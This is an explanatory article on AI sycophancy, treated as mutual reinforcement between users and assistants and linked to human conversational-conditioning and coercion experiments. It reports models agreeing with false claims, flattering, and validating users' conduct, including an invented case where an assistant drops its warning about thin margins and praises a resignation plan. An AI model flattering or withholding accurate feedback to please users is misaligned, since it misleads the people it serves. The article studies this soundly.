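# Reciprocal reinforcement between users and models as a driver of sycophancy

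## Sycophancy, feedback training and the basic terms of reinforcement

Sycophancy, in artificial intelligence research, is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Researchers study it mostly in large language models, the text-producing systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies train these models partly on people's reactions to their answers, and people often react well to being told they are right. A user's approval may therefore make a model more agreeable, and the model's agreement may make the user surer of a view or more eager to return. Behaviour analysis, the branch of psychology that studies how the consequences of an act change its frequency, calls two parties whose behaviour affects each other a dyad. Reciprocal reinforcement occurs when each party's behaviour strengthens the other's.

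In an invented example, a man asks an assistant whether his idea for a sock subscription business is sound. The assistant replies that the idea is promising and mentions, near the end, that margins may be thin. He writes back that this is the best advice he has had all year and that he is thinking of leaving his job to start the business. The assistant then praises his courage and doesn't mention the margins. He thanks the assistant and asks for help with a resignation letter.

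Drift is a gradual, unplanned change in the user, the model or both, like the one that led to the resignation letter. Drift does not by itself mean the answers were sycophantic. If the sock business is a good one, most of the encouragement was warranted.

### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy covers at least four behaviours. A model may agree with a false claim, such as a user's remark that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It may capitulate, answering "Canberra" and then switching to Sydney because the user objects without offering new evidence. It may overpraise a user's poem. It may also validate a user's conduct, such as by telling someone who read a partner's private messages that this was reasonable.

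*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviours in them by target (the user's position or the user as a person) and by how openly the model expresses them. The numbers below count papers, and one paper can appear in several cells.

| Target | Open form | Indirect form |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable claims | Contradicts a correct answer to side with the user's error (44) | Carries on without correcting a false premise (11) |
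| Opinions and values | Adopts or endorses the user's stance (30) | Picks evidence or framing that favours it (16) |
| Abilities and character | Praises or flatters (12) | Defers, or lowers its standards (1) |
| Emotions | Endorses feelings whether or not that is warranted (11) | Holds back feedback that might cause discomfort (5) |

Most of the research is on the top left corner of the scheme, which covers false agreement and capitulation on questions that have an answer key. Validation of conduct fits more than one category, since telling someone "you were right to do it" endorses both a moral opinion and a person. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) treats it as part of "social sycophancy", in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspectives and self-image. Personal questions have no answer key, so it is hard to tell from one reply whether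 the affirmation was excessive. The study compared models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions more often.

These differences affect how models rank. SycEval, which tests whether models yield to factual rebuttals, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covers, while ELEPHANT, which tests for validation and indirectness in personal advice, ranks Gemini as the least. Both results can be right because the tests measure different behaviours. Ye and colleagues asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours. Although 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, any two of them were likely to disagree about how sycophantic a given behaviour was (single-rater reliability was 0.184, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Switching from a correct to an incorrect answer under pushback got the highest average rating. Unwarranted praise also scored high, but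 quiet deference scored close to neutral.

If an experiment compares a flattering assistant with an argumentative one, a difference between their users could come from the flattery or from the arguing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) deals with this by using as its baseline a neutral assistant that presents several perspectives without taking sides. Two of its studies also include a challenging assistant.

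### Does it matter whether users notice?

In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object that researchers call answers sycophantic without measuring how people perceive them. They identified five ways of measuring the behaviour: giving the model a user persona, asking "Are you sure?", planting misleading keywords, showing misleading images, and having a second model judge the answers. None of the studies they reviewed measured human perception of sycophancy, though one used crowdworkers to judge overall performance. Batzner and colleagues prefer to reserve "sycophancy" for cases where researchers have measured that perception, and to use "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" elsewhere.

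*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) offered a partial reply a year later. In the study, 877 people across three samples read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. The ratings fell into three groups, which were uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (excessive flattery, eagerness to please) and excitement. Readers tended to think well of excited chatbots and badly of obsequious ones, and their views of uncritical agreement were mixed. Chatbots that the researchers had instructed to flatter scored higher, so people can recognize the behavior called sycophancy.

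But these people were reading someone else's conversation. Flattery aimed at a stranger is easier to spot than flattery aimed at oneself, so the scale doesn't measure what the flattered user perceives. This gap is a smaller problem for a theory of reinforcement than it appears, because a consequence can strengthen behaviour whether or not the person notices it. Praise can bring the man with the socks back even if he never thinks "I am being flattered." Claims about how users experience an assistant, or why they trust it, do require evidence of what users perceive.

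### The terms of reinforcement

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner analysed behaviour in three terms: the situation in which it occurs, the behaviour itself, and the consequence that follows. A contingency is the rule by which the consequence depends on the behaviour. In the sock conversation, the situation for the assistant is a message containing a hopeful plan, the behaviour is an encouraging answer, and the consequence is the man's thanks. For the man, the situation is an assistant that has just encouraged him, the behaviour is announcing a bolder plan, and the consequence is more encouragement. The two contingencies are linked because each message is both the consequence of the receiver's last message and the situation for the receiver's next one.

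A reinforcer is a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent, whether or not anyone intended that effect. If a user's thanks leave the assistant exactly as agreeable as before, they were not a reinforcer, however warm they were. The claim that users reinforce flattery therefore has to be tested, and the answer can differ between models.

Positive reinforcement strengthens a behaviour by adding something after it, as when a user praises an agreeable answer and then gets more agreeable answers. Negative reinforcement strengthens a behaviour by removing something unpleasant. People often misuse the term to mean punishment, which makes a behaviour rarer. Suppose a user complains that the assistant is being discouraging, the assistant withdraws its criticism, and the complaints stop. If the assistant withdraws criticism more often as a result, the end of the complaints has negatively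 reinforced that behaviour. The user may also have learned that complaining works.

Extinction is the decline of a behaviour when its reinforcer no longer follows. Suppose a writer habitually pastes each new paragraph into a chat window because the assistant always praises it. After an update, the assistant comments plainly instead, and the writer pastes less and less over the following weeks. The decline is often uneven, and the behaviour can intensify for a while first. For example, the writer might paste the same paragraph five times, hinting more and more openly that they want praise.

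The speed of extinction depends partly on the schedule, the rule for which instances of a behaviour are reinforced. Praise for every paragraph is continuous reinforcement. Praise for every fifth paragraph is a fixed-ratio schedule, and praise after an unpredictable number of paragraphs is a variable-ratio schedule. An app that gives one encouraging summary at the first check-in after each midnight comes close to a fixed-interval schedule. In laboratory studies, once reinforcement stops, behaviour that was reinforced only some of the time usually lasts longer than behaviour that was reinforced every time.

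An assistant that praises everything provides nearly continuous reinforcement, so the textbook prediction would be that the habit it reinforces fades quickly when the praise stops. This is only a prediction, and *Why Behavior Analysts Should Care About Digital Attachment* (Machado, 2026) lists the effect of continuous, on-demand reinforcement on extinction among the questions that digital platforms raise for behavior analysis.

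### How an assistant learns from preferences

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it on examples of good answers, and then on human preferences. In this last stage, people compare two or more answers to the same prompt and choose the best one. The developers use many of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to give preferred answers higher scores. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring answers more likely. This changes the language model's policy, which is its probability of giving each possible answer to a prompt.

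Real systems combine several training signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with the company's written rules and whether users like the answer, and explains that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. An April 2025 update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, and judged that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

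Feedback training resembles what Skinner described, and engineers borrowed the word reinforcement deliberately. *Reward is not enough* (2022) equates operant conditioning, Skinner's term for learning from consequences, with the optimisation of a policy. It rejects the view that agents' ability to build and use an internal state takes reinforcement learning beyond behaviourism. For sycophancy, the practical difference is who delivers the consequence. In preference training it is normally a reward model, built from the choices of people who may never have met the user. When a user thanks the model, the words can alter its next answer without changing its weights.

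### Three paths of influence, at three speeds

Ratings change a model's weights slowly, because a rating has to enter a dataset and then a training run before it affects anyone. The delay is best measured in months, since OpenAI made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in roughly the year to May 2025. Training also pools ratings from many users, so one person's thumbs-up has little effect on its own, and the resulting changes reach users who never rated anything. Some users already recognize this collective influence. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) records people who think users shape sycophancy collectively, as well as many who blame a business decision to keep customers engaged.

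A user's messages become part of the context, the text a model takes into account when it writes an answer. Through in-context adaptation, earlier messages can shift later answers within minutes, even though the model's weights stay fixed. An assistant with stored memory can carry the shift into conversations weeks later. Unlike training on pooled ratings, this adaptation is specific to the individual user.

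The model's answers change the user. A single conversation may leave someone more certain that they were right in a quarrel, whereas a habit of relying on the model takes weeks or months to form. The ordinary findings of behaviour analysis apply most directly here, because the learner is a human being.

*The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) offers a similar scheme with four mechanisms. Users state preferences through ratings and settings; systems with memory adapt to what users do, such as which answers they ask for again; users adapt to the system; and repeated exchanges become routines. The order runs roughly from fast to slow, but the paper gives no durations and presents the scheme as a heuristic, so the minutes, weeks and months above are estimates. Fabes and colleagues write that both user and chatbot have changed between interaction 10 and interaction 500.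 That is plausible if the assistant has memory. If it doesn't, each new conversation starts from the same place unless the company has updated the model or the user has changed.

The user and the conversation's context can influence each other many times in an afternoon, long before any rating from that afternoon reaches a training run. By then, the user who gave the rating may want something else.

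Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Alignment Without Understanding* that AI sycophancy runs overwhelmingly from machine to human, because users have little reason to flatter a system that has no status or feelings. This is probably right about flattery, but reciprocal reinforcement doesn't require users to flatter the model. A user who presses a button, drops an objection or returns the next day has also supplied a consequence. Du and colleagues also observe that models mostly agree with a stance only after the user has revealed it. This fits the three-term analysis well, since the stance is the situation that sets the occasion for agreement.

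### Studying machines as behaving things

In *Some Characteristics and Arguments in Favor of a Science of Machine Behavior*, Lanovaz (2022) proposes a new branch of behaviour analysis that would study a machine's output as behaviour, with human conduct as the variable the experimenter changes. In one suggested experiment, a person says a made-up word to a chatbot with a neutral face, then says the same word and smiles whenever the machine responds within two seconds. If responses increase in the smiling phase, and the machine's designers set up smiling as a reinforcer, then the contingency between responding and smiling controls the machine's behaviour. Lanovaz concedes that the internal mechanisms may differ greatly from those of animals, but argues that terms like "reinforcer" describe only how the environment affects behaviour.

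The Association for Behavior Analysis International (ABAI), the field's professional body, published a similar appeal on its blog. ABAI (2025) suggested starting with simple schedules, to see whether an AI system would pause after each reward on a fixed-ratio schedule, as laboratory animals do, and whether it would speed up as the next reward came due on a fixed-interval schedule. A quick search done for the post had found plenty on reinforcement learning in the computer-science sense, but nothing that could serve as the basis for a behavioural science of machines.

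Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026) have since run a similar experiment in *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*. Four language models played rock-paper-scissors and chose between two opponents, one of whom they could beat 70% of the time. After 40 rounds the odds switched. When the prompt had described the easier opponent as a weak player, all four models were insensitive to the switch, much as people are when they follow a rule that is no longer true. GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast were the most rigid. An instruction such as "be encouraging" might similarly outweigh a user's later reactions, but this is a guess, because the payoffs in the experiment were wins and losses in a game and no user was learning at the same time.

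Human experiments on dyads, in which each partner's responses serve as consequences for the other, focus on that missing learner. A limited literature search found no study that applied those experiments directly to people and chat assistants. Explaining sycophancy as reciprocal reinforcement therefore combines two literatures, one about people who condition each other and one about models and their users, and for now the connection between them is an analogy.

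## Experiments on how conversation partners reinforce each other

Psychologists first asked whether one person could condition another in ordinary conversation just by agreeing, which is a simpler question than whether two people can condition each other. In 1955, William Verplanck reported in *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation* that students could do this to their roommates in half an hour. Later researchers found it much harder to do.

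### Agreeing with every opinion

Seventeen students from Verplanck's course on the psychology of learning held conversations with 24 people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Most of the 24 were friends or roommates, but they also included a date, an uncle and a stranger. The pairs talked about topics such as vacations, Marxism, architecture and Liberace, mostly in student rooms and once over the telephone. The students counted opinions with pencil marks that looked like doodles. A statement counted as an opinion only if it began with a phrase such as "I think" or "it seems to me".

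For 17 of the 24 people, the first ten minutes were a baseline in which the student said almost nothing, apart from an occasional "What did you say?" when the conversation slowed. In the next ten minutes, the student responded to every opinion by either agreeing with it ("You're right", a nod, a smile) or paraphrasing it. In the last ten minutes, the student either ignored everything the person said or disagreed with every opinion. The median share of statements that were opinions rose from 0.32 to 0.56 and then fell to 0.33.

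The other seven people got agreement in the first and last periods and silence in the middle. Their median shares of opinions were 0.57, 0.30 and 0.60, so people warming up as a conversation goes on can't explain the rise in the main group. All 24 people gave a larger share of opinions when the student was reinforcing them than in the period before (for the group of seven, the silent period), and 21 gave a smaller share when the reinforcement stopped. They didn't talk more overall. The median in the main group stayed between five and six statements a minute throughout, so opinions were replacing other kinds of statements.

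The students agreed with every opinion, so the experiment shows that people offer more opinions to a listener who agrees with them. It doesn't show that any one opinion became firmer or more extreme. In the invented conversation about the sock business, Verplanck's result gives reason to expect the man to say "I think" more often, but no reason to expect him to become surer about the socks.

Paraphrasing people's opinions was about as effective as agreeing with them at getting people to give more. For the median person, the share of statements that were opinions doubled with paraphrase and rose by about three quarters with agreement in the same design, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect of paraphrase varied more, with both the smallest and the largest changes. A listener can paraphrase an opinion without agreeing with it, for example by replying "so you think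 the margins will hold up". People may therefore have been responding to attention as much as to approval. If so, an assistant that restates a user's view before criticising it could still encourage the user to keep giving views.

In the last ten minutes, some people got angry and complained that the student was being disagreeable or seemed uninterested. Others changed the subject or gathered facts to defend themselves. Seven of the 24 left the room or fell silent before the ten minutes were up. Verplanck compared the anger to what happens in other experiments when reinforcement stops. If anything, it should be easier for users to leave an assistant that has stopped agreeing than to walk out on a roommate, whom they will have to see again.

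### Could anyone repeat it?

Only one of Verplanck's students used a tape recorder. The rest decided on the spot what counted as a statement and what counted as an opinion, and they knew which result to expect. Verplanck rejected "without hesitation" the possibility that they had made up their data, because of their earlier work in the course and the internal consistency of the numbers. He also doubted that expectation had biased their counting, since some had been openly sceptical beforehand.

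In 1961 the behaviour analysts Nathan Azrin, William Holz, Roger Ulrich and Israel Goldiamond tried to repeat the experiment with their own students as experimenters. Only two of the 19 students managed to follow the procedure. According to *Allocation of speech in conversation* (Simon and Baum, 2017), most of the students either fabricated some or all of their data or departed from the instructions without reporting it.

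Azrin's group then tested whether anyone could follow the procedure. They trained four experimenters who had a master's degree or doctorate in psychology and long experience shaping animal behaviour. The four tried to hold casual conversations with 12 people while saying only that they agreed with the opinions they heard. All 12 left the room within ten minutes.

This makes Verplanck's clean result harder to trust, though it doesn't prove that his students invented anything, because the misconduct happened in a different class. His score of 24 out of 24 is also surprising for this field. *Shaping Appropriate Verbal Responses in a Social Situation* (Thompson, 1973) cites an earlier review in which about a quarter of experiments on conditioning speech found no increase at all. Ulrich tried again in 1962 with 151 student experimenters. About one in five completed the procedure, and their data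 showed no significant effect of agreeing or of stopping.

Verplanck's students may have lasted longer because they were mostly talking to friends, who put up with more. Three others in his class had reported that they couldn't undertake the experiment. These failures could also reflect mutual influence within the dyad. The script was written as if influence ran only from the student who agrees to the person who talks, but a friend's puzzled look or sudden silence is also a consequence for the student. If it pushed students back towards normal conversation, the subjects were controlling the experimenters. Azrin's group didn't measure this, so it remains a guess.

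A language model could follow the script without awkwardness and agree with every opinion for hours. Its users have less reason to walk out than Azrin's subjects did, because an assistant normally supplies information, drafts and suggestions along with its agreement. Bare agreement drove people away in 1961, but that is little evidence of how users respond when agreement comes with useful work, such as a finished resignation letter.

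### Does the speaker have to notice?

Verplanck reported that none of the 24 people realised what was going on. He also described the experiment to an acquaintance, who promptly tried it on him, and Verplanck gave more opinions without noticing. Whether people can be conditioned without awareness became one of the longest arguments in this literature.

This research began in 1955, when Joel Greenspoon asked people to say any words that came to mind and murmured "mmm-hmm" after each plural noun. They came to say plural nouns more often. Fewer than 15% of them could describe the connection, and Greenspoon left those people out of his analysis. In 1961 Don Dulany found that everyone conditioned in his own experiment was aware of the rule. Charles Spielberger and Stanley Levin showed that evidence of conditioning without awareness depended on how people were interviewed afterwards. When they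 judged awareness by four brief questions, they found conditioning in people who seemed unaware. After further, more specific questions, those who still seemed unaware had learned no more than a control group.

Greenspoon replied that detailed questioning can itself make people aware of the rule during the interview. He also pointed out that a correct report of the rule doesn't show whether noticing it changed the person's speech or resulted from that change.

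Dulany's explanation matters more for conversation than the dispute about interviews. Most of the people who showed conditioning took the murmur as a cue to stay on the same topic. Someone who says "diamonds" and hears "mmm-hmm" may go on to rubies, pearls and emeralds, producing more plural nouns without thinking about grammar. They are consciously following a rule that is wrong but happens to produce the behaviour being reinforced. A user could similarly take an assistant's "great question" to mean "keep going", and ask more questions of the same kind.

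The effect of knowing the real rule also varies. Paul Ekman, Leonard Krasner and Leonard Ullmann told half of their subjects beforehand that the experimenter would say "mm-hmm" whenever the behaviour under study occurred. That behaviour was the use of emotional words. The hint led people to use fewer emotional words if they believed the study measured personal problems, and more if they believed it measured empathy. Warning users that an assistant flatters them might therefore weaken the effect of the flattery or leave it unchanged, depending on what they think their reaction shows about them.

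In 1969 Howard Rosenfeld and Donald Baer argued that the usual method may itself create the awareness, because a person who recites words to a psychologist who murmurs in response will naturally treat the session as a puzzle to solve. They therefore told their subject, an interviewer, that he was the experimenter and that he should reinforce a particular movement made by the man he was interviewing. The interviewee was in fact working for Rosenfeld and Baer, and he used that same movement to reward the interviewer for choosing one of two verbal prompts.

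The trick worked because the interviewer took the movement as a sign that his conditioning was succeeding, which gave him a reason to repeat whatever he had said just before it. The interviewee could then reward the other prompt instead and see whether the interviewer switched to it. The interviewer switched seven times, and each time the prompt he had been using more often became the one he used less. Rosenfeld and Baer questioned him often during the experiment, but he never noticed the changes in his own speech. He had several theories about why his success with the interviewee came and went, all of them irrelevant.

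Seven reversals are hard to explain by chance or by a gradual change in the interviewer's mood. They are good evidence about that interviewer, but much weaker evidence about people in general. In 1970 Rosenfeld and Baer tested two more people, replacing the live interviewee with tape-recorded speech because a tape can't give unplanned cues through a smile or a change of tone. They again reported conditioning that the subject didn't notice. The method worked better with some people than with others, and they suggested that this might depend on the setting and on how each person already used the chosen words.

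The double-agent experiments resemble the exchange between a user and an assistant more than Verplanck's do, because the person being conditioned was trying to condition someone else. Similarly, a user who wants an assistant to sound less formal might repeat whichever phrasings seem to work, and the user's own writing might change as a result. The user would still describe this as training the assistant. Rosenfeld and Baer's experiment shows that one partner can be conditioned while believing he is conditioning the other. However, the other partner was following a set plan and did not learn from the exchange.

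### Dividing talk between two listeners

Verplanck's design compares a listener who agrees with a listener who is silent or hostile. Most people have a choice of listeners, and a user may have a choice between an assistant that flatters and a friend who doesn't. Behaviour analysts have an equation for choices like this. In 1961 Richard Herrnstein found that pigeons with two keys to peck divided their pecks in roughly the same proportion as the food each key delivered. William Baum later extended this into the generalised matching equation:

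log(B₁/B₂) = s · log(r₁/r₂) + log b

B₁ and B₂ are the amounts of behaviour directed at the two options, measured in responses or time spent. The rates at which the options deliver reinforcers are r₁ and r₂. The sensitivity, s, is how strongly behaviour follows the difference in reinforcers. The bias, b, is any preference unrelated to the reinforcers, such as a liking for the friend who sits nearer. If s and b both equal 1, behaviour matches reinforcement exactly.

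Suppose a woman talks to two friends for a total of 60 minutes, and the first agrees with her 20 times and the second five times. The ratio r₁/r₂ is 4. With perfect matching, she talks to the first friend four times as long, 48 minutes against 12. A more typical laboratory value of s is 0.8. The logarithm of 4 (to base 10) is 0.602, and 0.8 times 0.602 is 0.482, the logarithm of about 3.03, so she talks to the first friend for about 45 minutes and the second for 15. If s is 0, agreement makes no difference and she talks to each for 30 minutes. If s is −0.5, she prefers the less agreeable friend and talks to her for 40 minutes. In each case, a bias of 2 towards the first friend would double the ratio of time spent with the first friend to time spent with the second.

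The equation is informative only if the listeners' schedule of agreement doesn't guarantee a fit. Suppose two chat assistants each agree with nine messages out of ten, and a user sends 90 messages to one and ten to the other. The user receives 81 agreements from the first and nine from the second, so the ratio of messages and the ratio of agreements are both 9. The equation fits perfectly, even if the user chose the first assistant more often because it was cheaper. Simon and Baum raise this objection to McDowell and Caron's study of boys' conversations. It would apply equally to a search for matching in chat logs, because assistants reply to every message.

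Experimenters use variable-interval schedules so that talking more to a listener doesn't automatically bring proportionally more agreement. A signal tells the listener to agree at unpredictable times, regardless of how many remarks the speaker has made.

Rand Conger and Peter Killeen were the first to try this with conversation, in 1974. Each participant joined a discussion with two confederates, who posed as fellow participants but worked for the experimenters. Signals told the confederates when to agree, about once a minute between them, and after 15 minutes they swapped schedules. By the last five minutes of each schedule, participants were dividing their talk roughly in proportion to the agreement they got. Behaviour analysts have widely cited the study as evidence that people match in conversation. But it had only five participants, and four of them experienced only one pair of schedules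 and its reverse, so each of those four provided just two data points, which a straight line would fit whatever their values.

Borrero, Crisolo and colleagues (2007), in *An Application of the Matching Law to Social Dynamics*, used a similar procedure with 25 college students, who discussed juvenile delinquency for 20 or 30 minutes. Their pooled results looked more like matching in the first five minutes than in the last five. This is the reverse of what Conger and Killeen found and of what a theory of learning would predict, since people should need some time with a schedule before it affects them. Only nine students supplied enough data for individual analysis. For seven of them, the equation fitted the number of times they spoke better than the time they spent speaking.

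An earlier experiment by David Pierce, Frank Epling and Sylvia Greer gave people much more time. Six participants each attended seven one-hour sessions and used a switch to choose which of two confederates could hear them. The values of s ranged from −0.49 to 0.37. If one friend agreed four times as often as the other, she would get about 63% of the talk at the top of that range and about a third at the bottom.

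Simon and Baum designed their own experiment to settle the matter. Nine German speakers each attended two 90-minute discussions with the same two confederates, young women with similar first names and very similar clothes. Lights on a screen behind the participant signalled to each confederate when to approve. The planned ratio of one woman's approvals to the other's changed every 15 minutes, taking six values that ranged from 13:2 to 2:13. No participant suspected anything.

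In a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants, relative approval did not significantly predict how they divided their talk or their gaze. With the data pooled, s for talk was about 0.2, which in the example of the two friends would mean 34 minutes against 26. How often each confederate spoke to the participants did predict the division, but they talked more to the woman who talked less. Simon and Baum suggest that the participants were being polite and trying to draw the quieter woman in.

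The politeness result calls for caution because it was unplanned. The confederates were told to talk equally but didn't, much as Azrin's experimenters had failed to follow their instructions, so differences in their talk were not experimentally controlled. The nine people tested, all in one German city, may also share habits that others lack. Still, this test was longer and better controlled than Conger and Killeen's, covered a wider range of approval, and found almost no effect. Courtesy to a neglected speaker is also a reason to choose the less approving partner, but it has no obvious counterpart when someone chooses between an assistant and a friend, because the friend, even if neglected, isn't present.

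### Does approval strengthen speech or prompt it?

Simon and Baum prefer to explain the earlier positive results by induction rather than reinforcement, meaning that approval prompts speech without strengthening it. For example, when a listener says "Exactly!", the speaker turns to her and keeps talking. That talk comes after the approval, whereas a reinforcer acts on the behaviour that came before it. Conger and Killeen recorded how long people talked while looking at each confederate, but their confederates agreed whether or not the person was looking, so the more agreeable one may simply have drawn more glances.

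To test this, in one of the two sessions Simon and Baum had the confederate approve only after she had caught the participant's eye. If approval strengthens talking while looking, it should have more effect when it depends on looking. Requiring eye contact made no difference, which Simon and Baum take as support for induction. That support is weaker than it sounds, because approval had almost no effect in either session, so there was little effect to explain. Participants did start talking to the confederate who had just approved after 61% to 63% of approvals, so approval could have prompted them, but with only two confederates to choose between, that isn't far above an even split.

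Verplanck's experiment has the same ambiguity. His students agreed immediately after each opinion, which could have strengthened the speaker's habit of giving opinions, or the speaker could have learned from it that opinions were welcome. Both accounts predict more opinions while the agreement lasts and fewer when it stops. Verplanck had no comparison group in which the listener agreed equally often but at moments unrelated to the opinions. If the share of opinions had risen just as much in such a group, reinforcement would be the wrong explanation.

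Research on praise has run into the same difficulty. *Assessing Social Consequences for Task Completion in Individuals with Autism Spectrum Disorder* reports that praise kept two of six preschoolers working at tasks they had already mastered. Praise did not reinforce a new task for any of the four children given one, and any learning may have come from prompts. People also differ in what they find rewarding. Thompson describes a reanalysis of individual results in which "mmm-hmm" reinforced the speech of some subjects and punished that of others. *The operant conditioning of human motor behavior*, also by Verplanck, attributes success to whether the subject "cared" about the experimenter's behaviour. Failures became much rarer once the procedure forced people to respond to the intended reinforcer. Users probably differ at least as much in whether they care what an assistant thinks of their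 ideas.

The matching equation predicts behavior better when the reinforcer is social interaction. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* builds on experiments in which people could spend time on either side of a space while researchers varied how much social interaction was available on each side. The relative availability of interaction explained most of the variation in where people spent their time. An assistant that is always available to talk might therefore keep its users even if it agreed with them less, though none of these experiments involved conversation with a machine.

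The human evidence suggests that a listener's agreement can change what some people say within minutes, sometimes without their noticing. It doesn't show that people reliably drift towards the more agreeable of two partners, and it leaves open whether agreement is a reinforcer or a cue. If it is only a cue, a user talking to a flattering assistant should volunteer more opinions while the flattery lasts and return to normal in the next conversation with someone blunter. If it is a reinforcer, the habit should carry over to that conversation and fade only after several opinions have gone unrewarded.

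## How pairs settle into cooperation, coercion or shared misconduct

In the conversation experiments, one partner usually followed a script and only the other could learn. Outside the laboratory both partners learn, and each one's new habits change the consequences of the other's behavior. Some pairs settle into a self-sustaining pattern. They may spare each other harm, shout until one of them gives in, or encourage each other to break rules, and any of these patterns can develop without planning.

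### Rewarding someone you don't know is there

Two people can learn to reward each other even if neither knows the other exists. In the 1950s the psychologist Joseph Sidowski put pairs of people in separate rooms, attached electrodes to one hand of each person and gave each of them two buttons. One button gave the person in the other room a point, and the other gave that person a painful shock. Neither button affected the person pressing it. Sidowski and his colleagues called this the minimal social situation. Later experimenters dropped the shocks and used only positive and negative points. After 200 rounds, people in these experiments were typically choosing the button that rewarded their partner about 75% of the time.

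*Learning to cooperate without awareness in multiplayer minimal social situations* (Colman, Pulford and colleagues, 2010) illustrates a minimal social situation with children's snacks. Each morning Alf gives his son either raisins or cheese sticks, and Beth gives her daughter either popcorn or peanuts. The children always share their snacks at school, but their parents don't know this. Alf's son is allergic to peanuts and Beth's daughter is allergic to cheese. Whether each child falls ill therefore depends entirely on what the other child's parent packs.

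Suppose each parent packs the same snack again if their own child was well, and switches if their child was ill. In 1959, John Thibaut and Harold Kelley proposed this rule, called win–stay, lose–shift, as the way people learn in the minimal social situation. The table shows how the parents' choices change under the rule from each possible starting pair of snacks. Alf's snack comes first in each cell, and "safe" means safe for the other parent's child.

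| Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 and after |
|---|---|---|
| safe, safe | safe, safe | safe, safe |
| harmful, harmful | safe, safe | safe, safe |
| safe, harmful | harmful, harmful | safe, safe |
| harmful, safe | harmful, harmful | safe, safe |

If Alf starts with raisins and Beth with peanuts, Alf's son falls ill and Alf switches to cheese. Beth's daughter stays well, so Beth sticks with peanuts. The next day both children fall ill and both parents switch. From the third day both children are well, although neither parent has learned anything about allergies.

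The rule works this well only if both parents choose at the same time. Suppose they start with cheese and peanuts but take turns, with Alf going first. He switches to raisins. Beth's daughter recovers, so Beth keeps packing peanuts. Alf's son is still ill, so Alf goes back to cheese. That makes Beth's daughter ill, and Beth switches to popcorn. Alf's son is now well, so Alf keeps packing cheese. Beth's daughter is still ill, so Beth goes back to peanuts, and they are where they started. This cycle includes every combination that makes a child ill, so parents who take turns will never reach the safe snacks unless they start there or one parent breaks the rule. People mostly take turns in conversation too, so the quick success in the table is a poor guide to how fast two speakers would learn to please each other.

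Real people are slow to settle into cooperation even when they choose simultaneously. Colman's group had students press one of two keys 200 times, and after each press they received either 5 pence or nothing. Random delays hid the computer's wait for the other person, and none of the students guessed that anyone else was involved. Across the ten pairs, the share of presses that rewarded the partner rose from 57% in the first 50 rounds to 67% in the last 50. The rise was not significant in a standard comparison of the four blocks of rounds (p = 0.09), but it was significant in a time-series analysis, which is more sensitive to gradual trends.

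In groups of three, four and six, each player's choice determined the outcome for the next player in a ring. These groups showed no learning. If everyone followed win–stay, lose–shift perfectly, a group of four would always reach mutual reward, but a group of three would do so only if all three started with the same choice.

The students' mistakes explain much of this. They followed the "stay" half of the rule fairly well but hardly followed the "shift" half. After a reward, students in pairs switched keys 29% of the time in the first 50 rounds and 16% in the last 50. After getting nothing, students in groups of every size stayed with the same key about half the time, as they would by chance.

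Suppose people make such mistakes after 20% of rewards and 50% of failures. When one member of a cooperating pair slips, the pair can recover in two rounds if they make one correct decision after a reward and three after failures. The probability of getting all four right is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.1. A group of four needs 16 correct decisions over four rounds, which has a probability of about one in 2,400. Colman and colleagues simulated players who started with these error rates and gradually improved. The simulated pairs learned slowly and the larger groups barely learned, much as the students had. The researchers chose the error rates to fit the results, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, but the rates are also close to the students' actual error rates.

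Once two partners are rewarding each other, each partner's reward encourages them to repeat the choice that rewards the other. A slip can break this pattern, and knowing that they have a partner does little to prevent that. Five pairs who knew that their computers were linked did no better than the pairs who didn't know, finishing at 60%. Another five pairs could talk for up to a minute after every ten rounds, and they reached 80% by the last ten of their 50 rounds. These pairs also played for ten times as much money per round, and after round 30 the experimenter told them that they affected each other's payoffs, so talking may not explain the whole difference.

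The minimal social situation has no conflicts of interest, so Alf gives up nothing by packing raisins. In a family argument, one person often gets their way at the other's expense, and the same kind of learning can then lead to coercion.

### How giving in keeps a fight going

In behaviour analysis, coercion is a pattern in which one party's unpleasant behaviour is reinforced when the other gives in, and giving in is reinforced because the unpleasantness then stops. The psychologist Gerald Patterson developed the theory from interactions between aggressive children and their parents.

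In an invented example, a mother tells her six-year-old son to put his tablet away. He whines. She repeats the instruction more sharply, and he screams and kicks the table. She says he can have ten more minutes, and he goes quiet. Screaming ended the demand (negative reinforcement) and got him more time on the tablet (positive reinforcement). Giving in ended the screaming, which negatively reinforces giving in. If these consequences work as reinforcers, the boy will scream sooner next time, and his mother will give in sooner.

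On another evening the mother may shout so loudly that the boy drops the tablet, and then her shouting has worked. Mitnick, Slep and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Coercive Process Play a Role in Teen Dating Violence?* that because each party sometimes wins by escalating, a conflict can begin with both escalating to make the other back down. Behaviour that is rewarded only some of the time also tends to persist, so an occasional win may be enough to keep the shouting going.

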